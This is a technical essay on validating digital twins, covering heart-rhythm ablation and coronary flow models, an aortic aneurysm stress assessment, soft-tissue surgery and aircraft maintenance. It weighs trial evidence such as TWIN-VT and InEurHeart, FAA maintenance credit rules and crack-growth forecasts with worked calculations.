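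The developer should then report how often the twin refuses to give a result, as well as how accurate its results are. Suppose a twin would be wrong about 180 of 1,000 patients if it gave a result for all of them. It refuses for 300 patients, including 130 of those 180, and is wrong about 50 of the remaining 700, or 7 per cent. Refusing for 300 patients at random would have left the error rate at 18 per cent, so the refusal rule does pick out the doubtful cases. The rule also sends 300 people for a pressure-wire measurement, and a hospital should know before buying the software how many of them are likely to have calcified arteries.

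## Validating twins used to plan surgery and other procedures

A twin can pass all of these tests and still not help patients, because the surgeon may have chosen the same treatment without it, or the treatment it recommends may not work. Researchers can look for evidence at four levels.

| Level | Heart-rhythm example | Coronary example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a measurement | Tissue the twin picks out gives abnormal electrical signals | Estimated FFR matches the pressure wire |
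| Correct choice of target | The chosen spot lies on the circuit that sustains the arrhythmia | The chosen narrowing is the one that restricts flow |
| Effect on the procedure | Less time under anaesthesia | Fewer unnecessary catheter procedures |
| Effect on the patient | The arrhythmia does not return | Fewer heart attacks, less chest pain |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Twins used to plan treatment for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm in the heart's lower chambers, have results at all four levels, but no single twin has strong evidence at every level.

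### How a heart twin chooses where to burn

Ventricular tachycardia often starts in the scar left by a heart attack. Strands of surviving muscle run through the scar and conduct slowly, so an electrical wave can travel along a strand, circle back and enter it again. In catheter ablation, a doctor threads a wire into the heart and burns the narrow part of this circuit, called the isthmus. To find the isthmus, doctors usually have to provoke the arrhythmia and map it, which many patients' circulation cannot tolerate. *Personalized Heart Digital Twins Detect Substrate Abnormalities in Scar-Dependent Ventricular Tachycardia* (Waight, Prakosa and colleagues, 2025) reports recurrence rates of 31 to 48 per cent after ablation in recent large trials.

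Their twins use a method from Natalia Trayanova's group at Johns Hopkins University:

1. A contrast MRI scan shows the scar. Software labels each piece of muscle as dense scar, healthy tissue or "border zone", according to its brightness.
2. The software builds a mesh of about four million points. Healthy tissue gets the properties of a published model of human heart cells, border zone conducts more slowly, and dense scar does not conduct.
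3. The researchers stimulate the virtual heart from seven places, with six regular beats and then early extra ones, and see whether a wave keeps circling.
4. They apply virtual burns across the isthmus of each circuit. Each burn has a radius of 3.5 mm and goes through the whole wall.
5. They stimulate the heart again, because burns can create new circuits, and repeat until no arrhythmia starts.

The wave follows a reaction–diffusion equation, which in simplified form is

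∂V/∂t = ∇·(D∇V) − I/C

V is the voltage across the cell membrane, D describes how easily current spreads between cells, I is the current through the membrane and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first term on the right spreads the wave, and the second makes each cell fire and recover.

This heart twin is a mechanistic model, and a doctor can watch the electrical circuit that led to each ablation target. But only the shapes of the heart and scar are specific to the patient. The cell properties are the same for every patient, and the twin does not account for drugs or anaesthesia.

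### Agreement with the tissue

Waight and colleagues tested the twins at one London centre. They could use only 18 of the 37 patients they screened, mostly because implanted defibrillators spoiled the others' MRI images. Image quality improved as staff gained experience.

Neither the doctors who performed the ablations nor the expert who aligned the twin with the catheter map knew which sites the twin had predicted. The investigators who graded the electrical recordings did not know where in the heart each had come from. This blinding matters because investigators judge partly by eye whether a recording is abnormal.

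Within dense scar, 468 of 1,029 recordings at predicted sites were abnormal (45.5 per cent), compared with 519 of 1,611 elsewhere (32.2 per cent). Signals also lasted longer at predicted sites (82 milliseconds compared with 70). The twin therefore identifies worse tissue than chance would, but most recordings at its predicted sites were normal, and more than half of the abnormal recordings came from other sites.

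A second result looks stronger, with 21 of the 26 zones where the wave slowed sharply lying within 5 mm of a predicted site. But the aligned surfaces of the twin and the catheter map were on average 4 mm apart, so the alignment error was nearly as large as the 5 mm allowed for a match. That margin is also generous, because the average predicted site measures about 26 by 7.5 mm and adding 5 mm all round roughly triples its area. To interpret the result fairly, we would need to know how many zones the same number of randomly placed sites would have caught.

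### Agreement with the circuit

Abnormal tissue is only a proxy for the isthmus. In a second paper on the same 18 patients, *Heart Digital Twins Predict Features of Invasive Reentrant Circuits and Ablation Lesions*, Waight, Prakosa and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions with circuits that doctors provoked and mapped. The doctors started 43 arrhythmias and found the characteristic signal of an isthmus in 16. In 13 of those (81 per cent), the signal lay within 5 mm of a predicted site. The most direct evidence of an isthmus is a burn that stops the arrhythmia while it is running. This happened in five cases, and four of those burns were at predicted sites.

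The twins also predicted many targets that nobody confirmed. They produced 92 arrhythmias, more than twice as many as the doctors, and the positive predictive value was 21.7 per cent, so nearly four in five positive predictions had no confirmed isthmus. Waight and colleagues give several possible reasons: the doctors stimulated the heart from fewer places, anaesthesia and leftover drugs may have suppressed some circuits, and the doctors mapped the outer surface of the heart in only five patients, although the twins placed 40 of the 92 circuits there. The study cannot show whether the unconfirmed targets are real circuits that could cause a recurrence or errors that would lead a doctor to burn harmless muscle.

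Thirty of the 92 circuits are especially hard to check because they appeared only after the virtual burns, and doctors can't map them in the patient before making the same burns.

All 18 twins could sustain an arrhythmia, whereas doctors could start a regular one in only 15 of the patients. The paper reports this as 100 per cent sensitivity, but any test that was positive for every patient would score the same. The positive results are probably correct, since every patient was being treated for ventricular tachycardia, but the study doesn't test whether a twin can be used to identify a safe heart.

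These patients provide little evidence that ablation guided by a twin would spare healthy muscle. The doctors worked without the twins and burned an average of 11.5 square centimetres per patient, while the twins' targets covered 10.9.

### Simulation compared with anatomy alone

Simpler software can look for channels of border zone between areas of dense scar without simulating the heart's electrical activity. In a third paper on the same patients, *Comparison of Combined Anatomical and Functional Modelling with Purely Anatomical Assessment*, Waight, Prakosa and colleagues (2026) ran both this software and the electrical simulation on the same MRI scans.

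| | Anatomy alone | Electrical simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Targets per patient | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Total target area per patient | 9.9 cm² | 9.8 cm² |
| Abnormal recordings found (sensitivity) | 25% | 51% |
| Normal recordings correctly left out (specificity) | 71% | 70% |
| Slow zones within 5 mm of a target | 14 of 26 | 21 of 26 |
| Isthmus signals found | 8 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

This comparison provides part of the missing baseline because the two methods marked the same total area. The simulation found twice as many abnormal recordings with no loss of specificity, which is good evidence that the electrical equations help. The slow-zone result is less convincing because some of the extra matches probably come from the shape of the targets. The simulation's many small targets have more total edge than the other method's few long ones, so a 5 mm margin around them covers more tissue, roughly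 a third more based on the average dimensions.

The result also depends on how the software labels the scar. Both methods used the same brightness thresholds, and moving a threshold can open or close a channel. To account for this, *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* builds several versions of the scar for each patient. It compares the electrocardiogram (ECG) that each simulated circuit would produce with the patient's recorded ECG, then combines the plausible circuits into a heatmap of targets. The heatmap lets a doctor see which targets persist when the scar's boundary moves, which a single set of targets would not show.

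### TWIN-VT

TWIN-VT was the first clinical trial in which twins from Trayanova's group directed the treatment. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results as a letter in April 2026. *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026), a physicist's commentary that quotes the letter, notes that the FDA limited the trial to one hospital and 10 patients. All had previously had a heart attack, and the trial had no control group.

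ScienceAlert (2026) reports that cardiologists loaded the twin's targets into their navigation system and aimed only at those, instead of searching for their own. The model's influence was therefore high. The doctors' one independent check was to try to restart the arrhythmia at the end of the procedure. They could not restart it in any of the 10 patients, and there were no complications around the time of the procedure.

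Accounts of the patients' outcomes appear to conflict. Johns Hopkins University's *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* reports that all 10 patients were free of arrhythmia after more than a year. epocrates' *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026), a synopsis for doctors, reports that 8 of 10 had no recurrence while off drugs over an average of about 13 months, and that two had early recurrences that resolved after a change in therapy. The university's release also mentions that two patients had a brief episode while healing, and ReachMD's *Digital Twin–Guided VT Ablation Shows Early Feasibility* (2026) likewise separates these early episodes from the later follow-up.

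The accounts largely agree on the events but differ on what counts as a recurrence. Two of the 10 patients had a recurrence if counting starts on the day of the procedure, but none did if the healing period is excluded. Either convention is defensible if the researchers choose it beforehand, but any report of "100 per cent" should state that it excludes the healing period. The problem is common enough that *Heterogeneity of outcomes reporting in catheter ablation trials for ventricular tachycardia* (2026) reviewed trials and registries going back to 2000 to see how differing definitions affect the reported results.

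Even with no failures, 10 patients say little about the true failure rate. If each patient has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing none in 10 is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The result is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent (the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit). If the two early episodes count as failures, the limit rises to about 51 per cent. By the same calculation, finding no serious complications in 10 patients does not rule out a rate of one in five.

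The university compares its result with a 60 per cent success rate for ordinary ablation. The table shows how often ordinary ablation would do as well in 10 patients by chance if its success rate were 60 per cent, and if it were 67 per cent, as in the conventional group of the InEurHeart trial.

| True success rate of ordinary ablation | Chance of 10 successes in 10 | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
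| 60% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 67% | 1.8% | 31% |

The result is unlikely to be due to luck if the healing period is left out, but could easily be if it is included. Neither calculation corrects for the choice of patients, who needed a good MRI scan and were treated at the hospital that developed the method. The trial also had no control group, so it cannot establish that the procedures are faster and more accurate than traditional ones, as the university says in its release.

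The end-of-procedure test, in which doctors try to restart the arrhythmia after ablation, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Waight and colleagues caution that its result is an uncertain guide to whether the arrhythmia returns in the long run. TWIN-VT does show that doctors can use the twin's targets during real procedures and that larger trials are reasonable.

### InEurHeart

The randomised trial InEurHeart tested a different kind of software. Doctors at 14 centres in France, Germany, Switzerland and Austria treated 113 patients who had ventricular tachycardia after a heart attack. One group had ablation guided by a model made from a CT scan, and the other had conventional ablation. The results appeared in the *European Heart Journal* in February 2026. IHU Liryc (2026), the Bordeaux heart-rhythm institute whose researchers coordinated the trial, reports the main figures.

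| | Guided by the model | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Average duration | 120 min | 149 min |
| No recurrence at one year | 77% | 67% |
| Major complications | 1.8% | 3.5% |

The trial's registered primary endpoint was the duration of the procedure, according to Tundra Space's *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia (InEurHeart Study)*. Procedures that used the model were 29 minutes, or 19 per cent, shorter. Randomisation makes this much better evidence than a comparison with past patients, although doctors know whether they are using a model and partly control how long they take. An earlier comparison without randomisation, *VT ablation based on CT imaging substrate visualization*, found no such saving, with its two groups of 48 patients averaging 158 and 151 minutes.

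The recurrence figures are encouraging, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With about 56 patients in each group, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from 6 points worse to 26 points better. A trial would need about 620 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. The difference in complications is probably one patient against two. IHU Liryc also reports that arrhythmia episodes fell by 90 per cent in the guided group, but conventional ablation reduces episodes too, so without a figure for the other group this does not show whether the model helped.

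IHU Liryc, whose spin-off inHEART makes the model, calls it a digital twin, but the trial's registration describes it as an image-based 3D heart model with detailed anatomy and ablation targets. Sacristan, Cochet and colleagues (2025) report in *Imaging‐Aided VT Ablation. Long‐Term Results From a Pilot Study* that they used this software to choose targets based on variations in the thickness of the heart wall, which served as a substitute for mapped circuits. That method does not calculate how an electrical wave travels or what effect an ablation would have.

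| | TWIN-VT | InEurHeart |
|---|---|---|
| What the "twin" is | Simulation of electrical waves and virtual burns | Anatomical model with suggested targets |
| Scan | MRI | CT |
| Patients | 10 at one US hospital | 113 at 14 European centres |
| Control group | None | Randomised |
| Strongest result | Arrhythmia could not be restarted in any patient | Procedures 29 minutes shorter |

The randomised evidence in ventricular tachycardia therefore concerns the anatomical model, and the only evidence for the physics-based twin is the uncontrolled series. A manufacturer of an electrical simulation cannot cite InEurHeart as support for the equations in its simulation. Neither model is a full digital twin under the National Academies' definition unless it is updated with later data from the patient.

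Randomised evidence supports the use of simulation in treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers. *Digital Twin Models in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review, describes a trial in which 87 patients received either a standard set of burns or whichever of five sets worked best in a simulation of their own heart. After 12 months the arrhythmia had returned in 14 per cent of the simulation group and 41 per cent of the standard group. This result doesn't apply directly to twins used to find a narrow isthmus, because choosing among five established patterns is easier. The review also describes a similar trial in which simulation was no more effective than standard practice, though it reduced the area burned.

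### What these trials imply for learned surrogates

The electrical twin takes hours to run on a high-performance computer. Trayanova's group wants to provide results on a desktop within minutes, and Waight and colleagues expect machine learning to help. A machine-learning surrogate would be a new model, so the results from TWIN-VT patients would support it only if it identified the same targets as the full simulation.

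A surrogate's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will find the right targets, because a circuit either keeps going or dies out. Suppose a wave travels round a 120 mm path at 0.4 mm per millisecond, and the tissue needs 280 milliseconds to recover after each beat. The wave covers 112 mm in that time, so the tissue ahead has always recovered when the wave reaches it, and the arrhythmia continues. If a surrogate makes the wave 8 per cent too fast, the wave covers 121 mm in the same time, runs into tissue that has not recovered, and stops. The simulation then shows no circuit and no target, even though an 8 per cent speed error would look respectable in a table of average errors. A missed target also changes every later round of virtual burns.

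A developer should therefore run both models on the same new patients, with their scars varied within realistic limits, and count the targets that appear in only one model's results. The full simulation may be wrong where the results differ, so some of those cases need mapping in real patients.

InEurHeart supports a different use of machine learning. According to IHU Liryc, artificial intelligence helped produce the 3D model from the scan. The trial tested that step as part of the whole procedure, and doctors could see the resulting model. It provides no evidence about replacing the laws of electrical conduction with a neural network.

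### Coronary flow after the accuracy studies

Two large randomised trials went beyond agreement with the pressure wire and tested whether CT-based FFR software changes what happens to patients.

The FORECAST trial (2021) assigned 1,400 British patients with chest pain either to usual care or to a CT scan, followed by FFR software if the scan showed a suspicious narrowing. In the software group, 19 per cent had an invasive angiogram, in which a doctor threads a catheter to the heart to image the arteries, compared with 25 per cent in usual care. Costs and rates of serious heart problems were similar. The PRECISE trial (2023) enrolled about 2,100 patients and compared usual care with a strategy that included the software. It counted deaths, heart attacks and catheter procedures that found no blocked artery. At least one of these happened to 4.2 per cent of patients under the new strategy and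 11.3 per cent under usual care, and nearly all of the difference came from the catheter procedures. The new strategy also sent the lowest-risk patients home without an immediate test, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the software.

Both trials support using the software to decide who needs an invasive test, but neither shows that it prevents heart attacks or tests the planning version, which predicts FFR after a virtual stent. Validating that version requires comparing a prediction made before the procedure with a pressure-wire reading taken after a real stent of the same length is placed in the same position.

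These results also come only from HeartFlow's software. In October 2026 the FDA cleared another product, FFR-IQ, from the US company Elucid. Clearance allows Elucid to sell FFR-IQ, but it doesn't mean the findings of FORECAST or PRECISE apply to it. A hospital should ask for the study behind any accuracy figures Elucid announces.

### A worked assessment for an aortic aneurysm

Some twins support a decision whose outcome nobody can observe for years. An ascending aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the main artery just above the heart. It can tear, which is often fatal, and replacing it means open-heart surgery. Surgeons commonly operate when the diameter reaches about 5.5 cm, but some smaller aneurysms tear, so a model that computes the stress in the wall could be useful. An assessment along the lines of the FDA's nine steps might begin like this:

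| Part of the assessment | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Question of interest | Should this patient, whose aorta measures 5.0 cm, have surgery now? |
| Context of use | The model estimates wall stress from a CT scan and blood pressure; the surgeon also considers growth, family history and diameter |
| Model influence | Medium |
| Decision consequence | High: a fatal tear or an unnecessary major operation |
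| Evidence within reach | Pressure tests on a replica; wall movement on scans; tissue removed during surgery |
| Evidence that is hard to get | Which untreated patients later have a tear |

For a thin-walled tube with internal pressure P, radius r and wall thickness t, the stress around the wall is

σ = Pr/t

At a pressure of 120 mmHg (16 kPa), a radius of 25 mm and a wall thickness of 2 mm, the stress is 200 kPa. If the wall is really 1.5 mm thick, the stress is 267 kPa, a third higher. Ordinary CT measures the radius well but the thickness poorly.

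When judging predicted stress, a reviewer should give little weight to a match between the wall's predicted movement during a heartbeat and its movement on the scan, however close, because how far the wall stretches depends on its stiffness multiplied by its thickness. A wall 2 mm thick and a wall 1.5 mm thick that is a third stiffer move identically, so the model could match every frame of the scan and still have the stress wrong by a third.

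Tissue from surgery is better evidence, because a laboratory can measure its thickness and find the stress at which it breaks. But the samples come only from patients whose surgeons chose to operate, so they will include few of the smaller aneurysms the model is supposed to help with. Following untreated patients avoids that problem but takes a long time. If 1 per cent have a tear each year, there will be about 10 tears in the first year of a study of 1,000 patients.

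On this evidence, a surgeon could reasonably scan a patient more often because of a high stress estimate. Using a low estimate to postpone an operation that the diameter already justifies would require much more evidence, because thickness errors could make dangerous stress appear low.

### Soft tissue that moves during the operation

A further problem in brain and liver surgery is that the organ changes shape after the scan. Once a surgeon opens the skull, fluid drains and the brain sags, so a tumour is no longer where the scan showed it. A deformation model estimates the new position from camera or ultrasound images, but the stiffness of the patient's tissue is unknown and differs between tumour and healthy tissue.

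The effect of an error in the assumed stiffness depends on whether the developer gives the model an estimated force or a measured movement. Suppose a layer of tissue 60 mm thick rests on bone, its surface sinks by 12 mm, and a tumour lies halfway down. If the model starts from an estimated force, halving the assumed stiffness doubles every predicted movement. If it starts from the measured movement of the surface and the tissue is uniform, the tumour moves 6 mm whatever the stiffness is. Measuring the surface therefore removes much of the uncertainty, even when the stiffness is unknown.

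Fitting the model to the surface does not remove all of the error in the tumour's predicted movement. If the lower half of the tissue is twice as stiff as the upper half, the tumour moves only 4 mm, not the predicted 6 mm. The models with and without this stiffness difference both match the surface perfectly, so surface measurements cannot reveal the 2 mm error. The developer needs measurements at depth, for example from ultrasound or small implanted markers, and must keep some of them out of the fit to test the prediction near the tumour.

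The tissue also changes as the surgeon works. Cutting a ligament frees one side of the liver, and removing part of a tumour leaves a cavity that can collapse. A model validated before the first cut may then have the wrong connections between tissues as well as the wrong stiffness, and adjusting the stiffness will not correct the connections. Developers should therefore report errors separately for each stage of the operation, and the display should warn the surgeon if depth has not been measured since a major cut.

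## Validating twins used in aircraft maintenance

Engineers can test a maintenance twin in ways that doctors cannot test a heart twin. They can load a spare wing until it cracks, or take a gearbox apart to see whether the predicted damage is there. But aircraft parts seldom fail in service because maintenance prevents it, so service records contain few of the failures a twin is supposed to predict. How much this lack of failure data matters depends on how the operator uses the twin's recommendations.

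### Adding an inspection or removing one

An airline can be stricter than its maintenance programme requires. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) gives the example of an operator that removes a brake with 5 per cent of its wear left, rather than at the manufacturer's alert level of 2 per cent, to avoid a more expensive repair. The FAA requires no authorisation for extra tasks that do not affect airworthiness. An operator can relax an alert level or interval only if the monitoring system has a special design approval.

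Rajamani's *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* describes a typical relaxed inspection schedule. Worn engine bearings shed metal into the oil, where a magnetic plug collects it, and mechanics check the plug every 100 flight hours. The manufacturer adds a sensor that monitors the debris continuously and decides that checking the plug every 500 hours is enough. This saves the operator four checks in every 500 hours. However, if the sensor fails unnoticed, a bearing can deteriorate for up to 500 hours before anyone looks at the plug.

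A twin can be accurate enough to justify adding inspections but not removing them. Suppose 12 of 1,000 places on a fleet have cracks, and a twin flags 30 places, including 10 of the 12. If the airline keeps its schedule and also inspects the flagged places early, it finds 10 cracks sooner and makes 20 unnecessary inspections, and the scheduled inspections can still find the other two cracks. If it inspects only the flagged places, it does not check the places where those two cracks are.

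### What maintenance credit requires

The FAA calls such changes "maintenance credit" when monitoring is the only source of information for judging airworthiness and adjusting the interval or scope of maintenance. Aerossurance's *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit* reports how Alastair Healey of EASA explained the word "credit". In the early 1990s, authorities approved helicopter monitors as harmless to the aircraft without approving what the monitors did, a position known as "no hazard no credit".

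An airline needs two approvals. The holder of the design approval, usually the manufacturer, has the monitoring system certified for credit and sets standards for its data and analysis. The airline then applies for an authorisation called D302, naming the fleet, the monitored systems and the people responsible, and explaining how it will use the results. The FAA issued this guidance as Advisory Circular 43-218 in July 2022 and made editorial updates in December 2025. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply, and operators may propose another.

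Some of its provisions would affect a crack-growth twin directly. The FAA classes a monitoring function as critical by default if it fulfils an airworthiness limitation, which is a mandatory maintenance requirement. Rajamani notes that these limitations include maintenance of structures with a limited fatigue life, so many crack forecasts would be classed as critical by default. Monitoring also cannot replace a "required inspection item", a task important enough to need a separate inspector. When data are missing, the airline may have to return to manual inspection, so it has to keep the necessary tools and skills.

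The FAA also wants airlines to receive all measured data in an interpretable format and in engineering units. An engineer can then see whether a strain reading is plausible, but the data do not show how a model turned the reading into a forecast.

For helicopters, the relevant guidance is MG 15, a section of Advisory Circular 29-2C. The FAA's *Advisory Circulars (ACs)* page lists the circular as active, with changes 1 to 9 incorporated. In slides on MG 15, the FAA (2012) lists three requirements for credit: qualified equipment in the aircraft and on the ground, validation of the specific credit, and instructions for keeping the system airworthy. These apply to the whole process, from collecting data in flight to producing a result people can use with little further processing, so a developer has to account for the sensor and the office computer as well as the algorithm. EASA no longer recognises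 MG 15 for certifying vibration monitors and has its own guidance, so a manufacturer selling in both markets has to satisfy two documents.

Meissner, Pohya and colleagues point out in *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (2025) that MG 15 excludes monitoring of functions whose failure could be catastrophic. For the functions it covers, the applicant must show an understanding of the underlying physics, choose a suitable validation method and plan a controlled introduction into service. A mechanistic model should make it easier to show an understanding of the physics, but it does not reduce the need for suitable validation or a controlled introduction.

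Large aeroplanes have no equivalent of MG 15. Meissner and colleagues also criticise the 2022 circular because it leaves the design-approval holder to supply the technical information but doesn't specify how to show that the system works. Industry guidance fills part of the gap. Airlines and manufacturers plan scheduled maintenance using a procedure called MSG-3, in which they first rate how serious a failure would be and then assign a task to prevent or find it. Rajamani describes a new third step, in which the manufacturer decides whether monitoring can replace all or part of that task.

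The standards organisation SAE International went further in May 2025 by publishing ARP7122, which covers monitoring designed into an aircraft from the start rather than based on a traditional maintenance task. It contains nine questions about the system's justification, design, safeguards and documentation. Rajamani calls it a roadmap and says more prescriptive guidance will take time. Developers still have to propose how many missed cracks are acceptable and how to count them.

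### Approvals so far

HeliHub (2010) reported that no civil helicopter operator had yet obtained a maintenance credit. Approvals for airliners came later. Meissner and colleagues list three, all for structural health monitoring. They cover the installation of WiFi antennas, fittings in the centre section of the Boeing 737's wing, and the 737's aft pressure bulkhead, which closes off the rear of the pressurised cabin. Rajamani links the antenna and bulkhead projects to Delta's maintenance division and says that ARP7122 describes five applications in detail. However, Meissner and colleagues, who include a Delta engineer, write that the technical details of the approved systems remain undisclosed and cannot guide other developers.

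These approvals are only a partial precedent for a twin. Meissner and colleagues define structural health monitoring as determining the current state of a structure. A sensor that detects existing cracks can therefore replace an inspection done today. A twin's forecast that no crack will become dangerous in the next 5,000 cycles also depends on how fast cracks grow and what loads the aircraft will meet.

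### How a 10 per cent error in stress uses up the margin

The Paris law shows how quickly a load error can use up a safety margin. Written out in terms of stress, it is

da/dN = C (ΔK)ᵐ, with ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

Here Δσ is the range of stress in each cycle and Y describes the shape of the part. With m = 3 and the same stress range in every cycle, adding up the growth from length a₀ to length a₁ gives the number of cycles:

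N = B (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁), where B = 2 / (C Y³ Δσ³ π^1.5)

Suppose B is 600,000 when lengths are in millimetres, inspectors can reliably find a 4 mm crack, and the part breaks when the crack reaches 64 mm. The forecast life between those lengths is 600,000 × (1/2 − 1/8), or 225,000 cycles.

Under the US military rule, inspectors check the part by the halfway point of that life, at 112,500 cycles. An operator confident in its twin might ask to wait until the three-quarter point, at 168,750 cycles. The table shows what happens if the real stress is 10 per cent higher than the twin's estimate, which makes the crack grow 33 per cent faster.

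| | Twin's forecast | Real stress 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles until the part breaks | 225,000 | 169,000 |
| Crack length after 112,500 cycles | 10.2 mm | 15.9 mm |
| Crack length after 168,750 cycles | 20.9 mm | 63.3 mm |

The inspection at half the life is still in good time. The later one comes about 300 cycles before the part breaks.

The same formula gives the largest stress error that each inspection schedule allows. An inspection at half the forecast life is in time if the crack grows less than twice as fast as forecast, so the real stress can be up to 26 per cent higher than assumed (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). At three-quarters of the life, the limit is 10 per cent. The same margin must also cover every other error in the forecast, including a high value of C in one batch of metal and the faster growth shortly before fracture. The margin at half the life was meant for such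 errors, and an operator who wants to use part of it needs evidence about all of them.

### What a learned part may estimate

In a crack model, stress is usually the best candidate for a learned part that engineers can check separately. A network can estimate the stress at a fitting from the aircraft's speed, weight, acceleration and control positions, and engineers can check its estimates by flying with strain gauges beside the fitting. This test doesn't require any cracks. To keep the stress error from changing the life by more than about 10 per cent, the estimate has to be within about 3 per cent, because 1.032³ is 1.10.

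C and m should come from laboratory specimens of the same metal, since crack lengths alone cannot separate C from the stress.

In 2019, Renato Nascimento and Felipe Viana published an early hybrid of this kind in *Fleet Prognosis with Physics-informed Recurrent Neural Networks*. At each load cycle, learned layers estimate ΔK from the load and the current crack length, and the Paris law converts ΔK into crack growth, which the model adds to the current length. They trained the model on complete load histories but on crack lengths from inspections of only part of the fleet. It predicted crack growth accurately even when the inspected aircraft were not typical of the rest.

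The fleet was synthetic, however, and its cracks followed the Paris law, so the model's equation was correct by construction. The result shows that sparse inspections can be enough to train a hybrid model whose physics is correct, but not how the learned layers would respond to overloads, corrosion or a faulty load record.

Even an accurate stress model covers only past flights. To forecast, the engineer has to make assumptions about future missions, and should repeat the calculation for the hardest flying the aircraft could plausibly do before its next inspection.

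### How an inspection updates the forecast

Suppose inspectors look at the part after 112,500 cycles and measure a crack of 15.9 mm, where the twin forecast 10.2 mm. There are at least two explanations. The crack may have started at 4 mm and grown 33 per cent faster than expected. Or it may have grown exactly as expected from 5.2 mm, because inspectors missed it last time. The remaining life differs:

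| Explanation | Cycles left until the part breaks |
|---|---|
| Original forecast, before the inspection | 112,500 |
| Crack started at 5.2 mm, normal growth | 75,000 |
| Crack started at 4 mm, growth 33% faster | 56,500 |

Using a program that only replaces the old crack length with the new one amounts to accepting the explanation in the second row, which is the more optimistic one. The engineer should plan for the third until there is evidence against it. Another measurement 20,000 cycles later would help, since the crack would then be 21.2 mm long under normal growth and 23.6 mm under fast growth. But the airline would probably repair a crack of this size immediately, which is right for safety but prevents that measurement. The engineer would then have to use measured stress, or cracks on similar aircraft, to tell the two explanations apart.

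If the starting length is known, the twin can combine its earlier belief with the new measurement by weighting each according to its precision. Say the engineer expected a growth rate of 1.00 times the forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the inspection implies 1.33 with a standard deviation of 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 1 mm in the measured length. The combined estimate is

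(1.00/0.15² + 1.33/0.04²) / (1/0.15² + 1/0.04²) = 1.31

with a standard deviation of 0.04. The measurement dominates because it is much more precise. If the software assumed the crack length was accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre, it would become far too confident.

An inspection that finds nothing also changes the forecast. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a crack and inspectors find 90 per cent of such cracks, a clean inspection reduces the chance to 1.1 per cent. If they find only 60 per cent, it reduces the chance to 4.3 per cent. The twin therefore needs the detection rate for the place inspected and the method used, as well as the result.

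### The US Air Force's airframe digital twin

The Air Force has tracked individual aircraft for decades. *Digital Engineering for Improved Aircraft Structural Integrity Program Execution* (Babish, 2023) describes how engineers already use each aircraft's flight records to adjust its inspection intervals. The airframe digital twin programme aimed to improve this process with more realistic crack growth models, explicit uncertainty and updates from inspections. In *Airframe Digital Twin Spiral 1*, Wang, Asher and colleagues (2017) describe the version General Electric and Lockheed Martin developed. They credit the basis of their approach to an original General Electric team that included Viana.

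Wang and colleagues planned to test the framework on two fighter wings. Jacks would load the wings repeatedly to imitate flight, inspectors would look for cracks at regular intervals, and engineers would feed the results into the model. The team chose ten locations on the wing to follow, planned the strain gauges, and deliberately cracked metal samples to develop the inspection method. Before the test, they calculated baseline predictions, including the probability that a location would fail during a single flight.

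Their report covers the preparation and those first predictions, which show that the software can process a realistic wing. The accuracy of the predictions could be checked only against the cracks in the loaded wings. Even a good result would support the crack model more than the load estimates, because engineers know the loads on a test wing much better than those on an aircraft in service. Two wings also provide little evidence about very small probabilities of failure, which depend on unusual combinations of weak metal, large flaws and high loads. An operator who scheduled inspections by such a probability, as the framework allows, would be relying on the part of the forecast that the test checks least.

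In the 1960s, the Air Force calculated an airframe's safe life by testing one full-size example and dividing the result by a safety factor. In December 1969 it lost an F-111 that was far short of its safe life, and four months later it lost an F-5. Babish explains that the method had allowed designs that could not tolerate flaws from manufacturing or service. The test poorly predicted the life of an aircraft with a defect, and the Air Force changed to the damage-tolerance method, which assumes a crack is present from the start.

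Babish concludes from five decades of results that analysis cannot replace most full-scale tests in the medium term. Static strength tests may be an exception, especially for expendable aircraft. Wieland reports in *Full Scale Validation Testing for Legacy Aircraft Finite Element Models* that the Air Force is running full-scale tests to validate new models of aircraft first tested up to 60 years ago, because the original test data are missing.

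The largest projects are not necessarily the best validated. NCMS's *USAF Digital Twin Efforts Progress at National Institute for Aviation Research (NIAR)* reports that a structural twin of the B-1 bomber began with one wing in 2020, grew to the whole airframe in 2021 and led to a six-year, $100 million contract. The contract shows that the Air Force finds the model useful, but it does not measure how well the model predicts cracks.

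### Engine-life models and NASA's simulated engines

Engines produce far more sensor data than airframes, yet much research on predicting an engine's remaining life uses simulated data. The standard datasets come from C-MAPSS, a NASA program that simulates a turbofan engine. Researchers run it with gradually worsening parts until the engine reaches a failure limit, so they know its exact remaining life at every moment, which airlines almost never know. A newer version of the datasets uses conditions recorded on real flights, such as altitude and speed, but the simulator still calculates the engine wear and sensor readings.

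Manuel Arias Chao and colleagues used the newer data in *Fusing Physics-based and Deep Learning Models for Prognostics* (2022). They adjusted hidden parameters in a physical engine model, such as the efficiency of a turbine, until the model matched the sensor readings. A neural network then predicted the engine's remaining life from both the readings and the hidden parameters. On nine simulated engines, the hybrid needed less training data than networks given only sensor data and made useful predictions earlier, extending the prediction horizon by nearly 127 per cent.

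This division of work is sensible because the hidden parameters have a physical meaning, so an engineer can see which part of the engine is deteriorating. But the same simulator supplied both the data and the physical model, which makes the parameters unusually easy to recover. A real engine may also have a drifting sensor, a replacement part or a kind of wear that the model does not include. The 127 per cent figure is good evidence that accurate physical features help a network, but it is weak evidence of how far ahead an airline could plan an engine removal.

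### Why service records are hard to use

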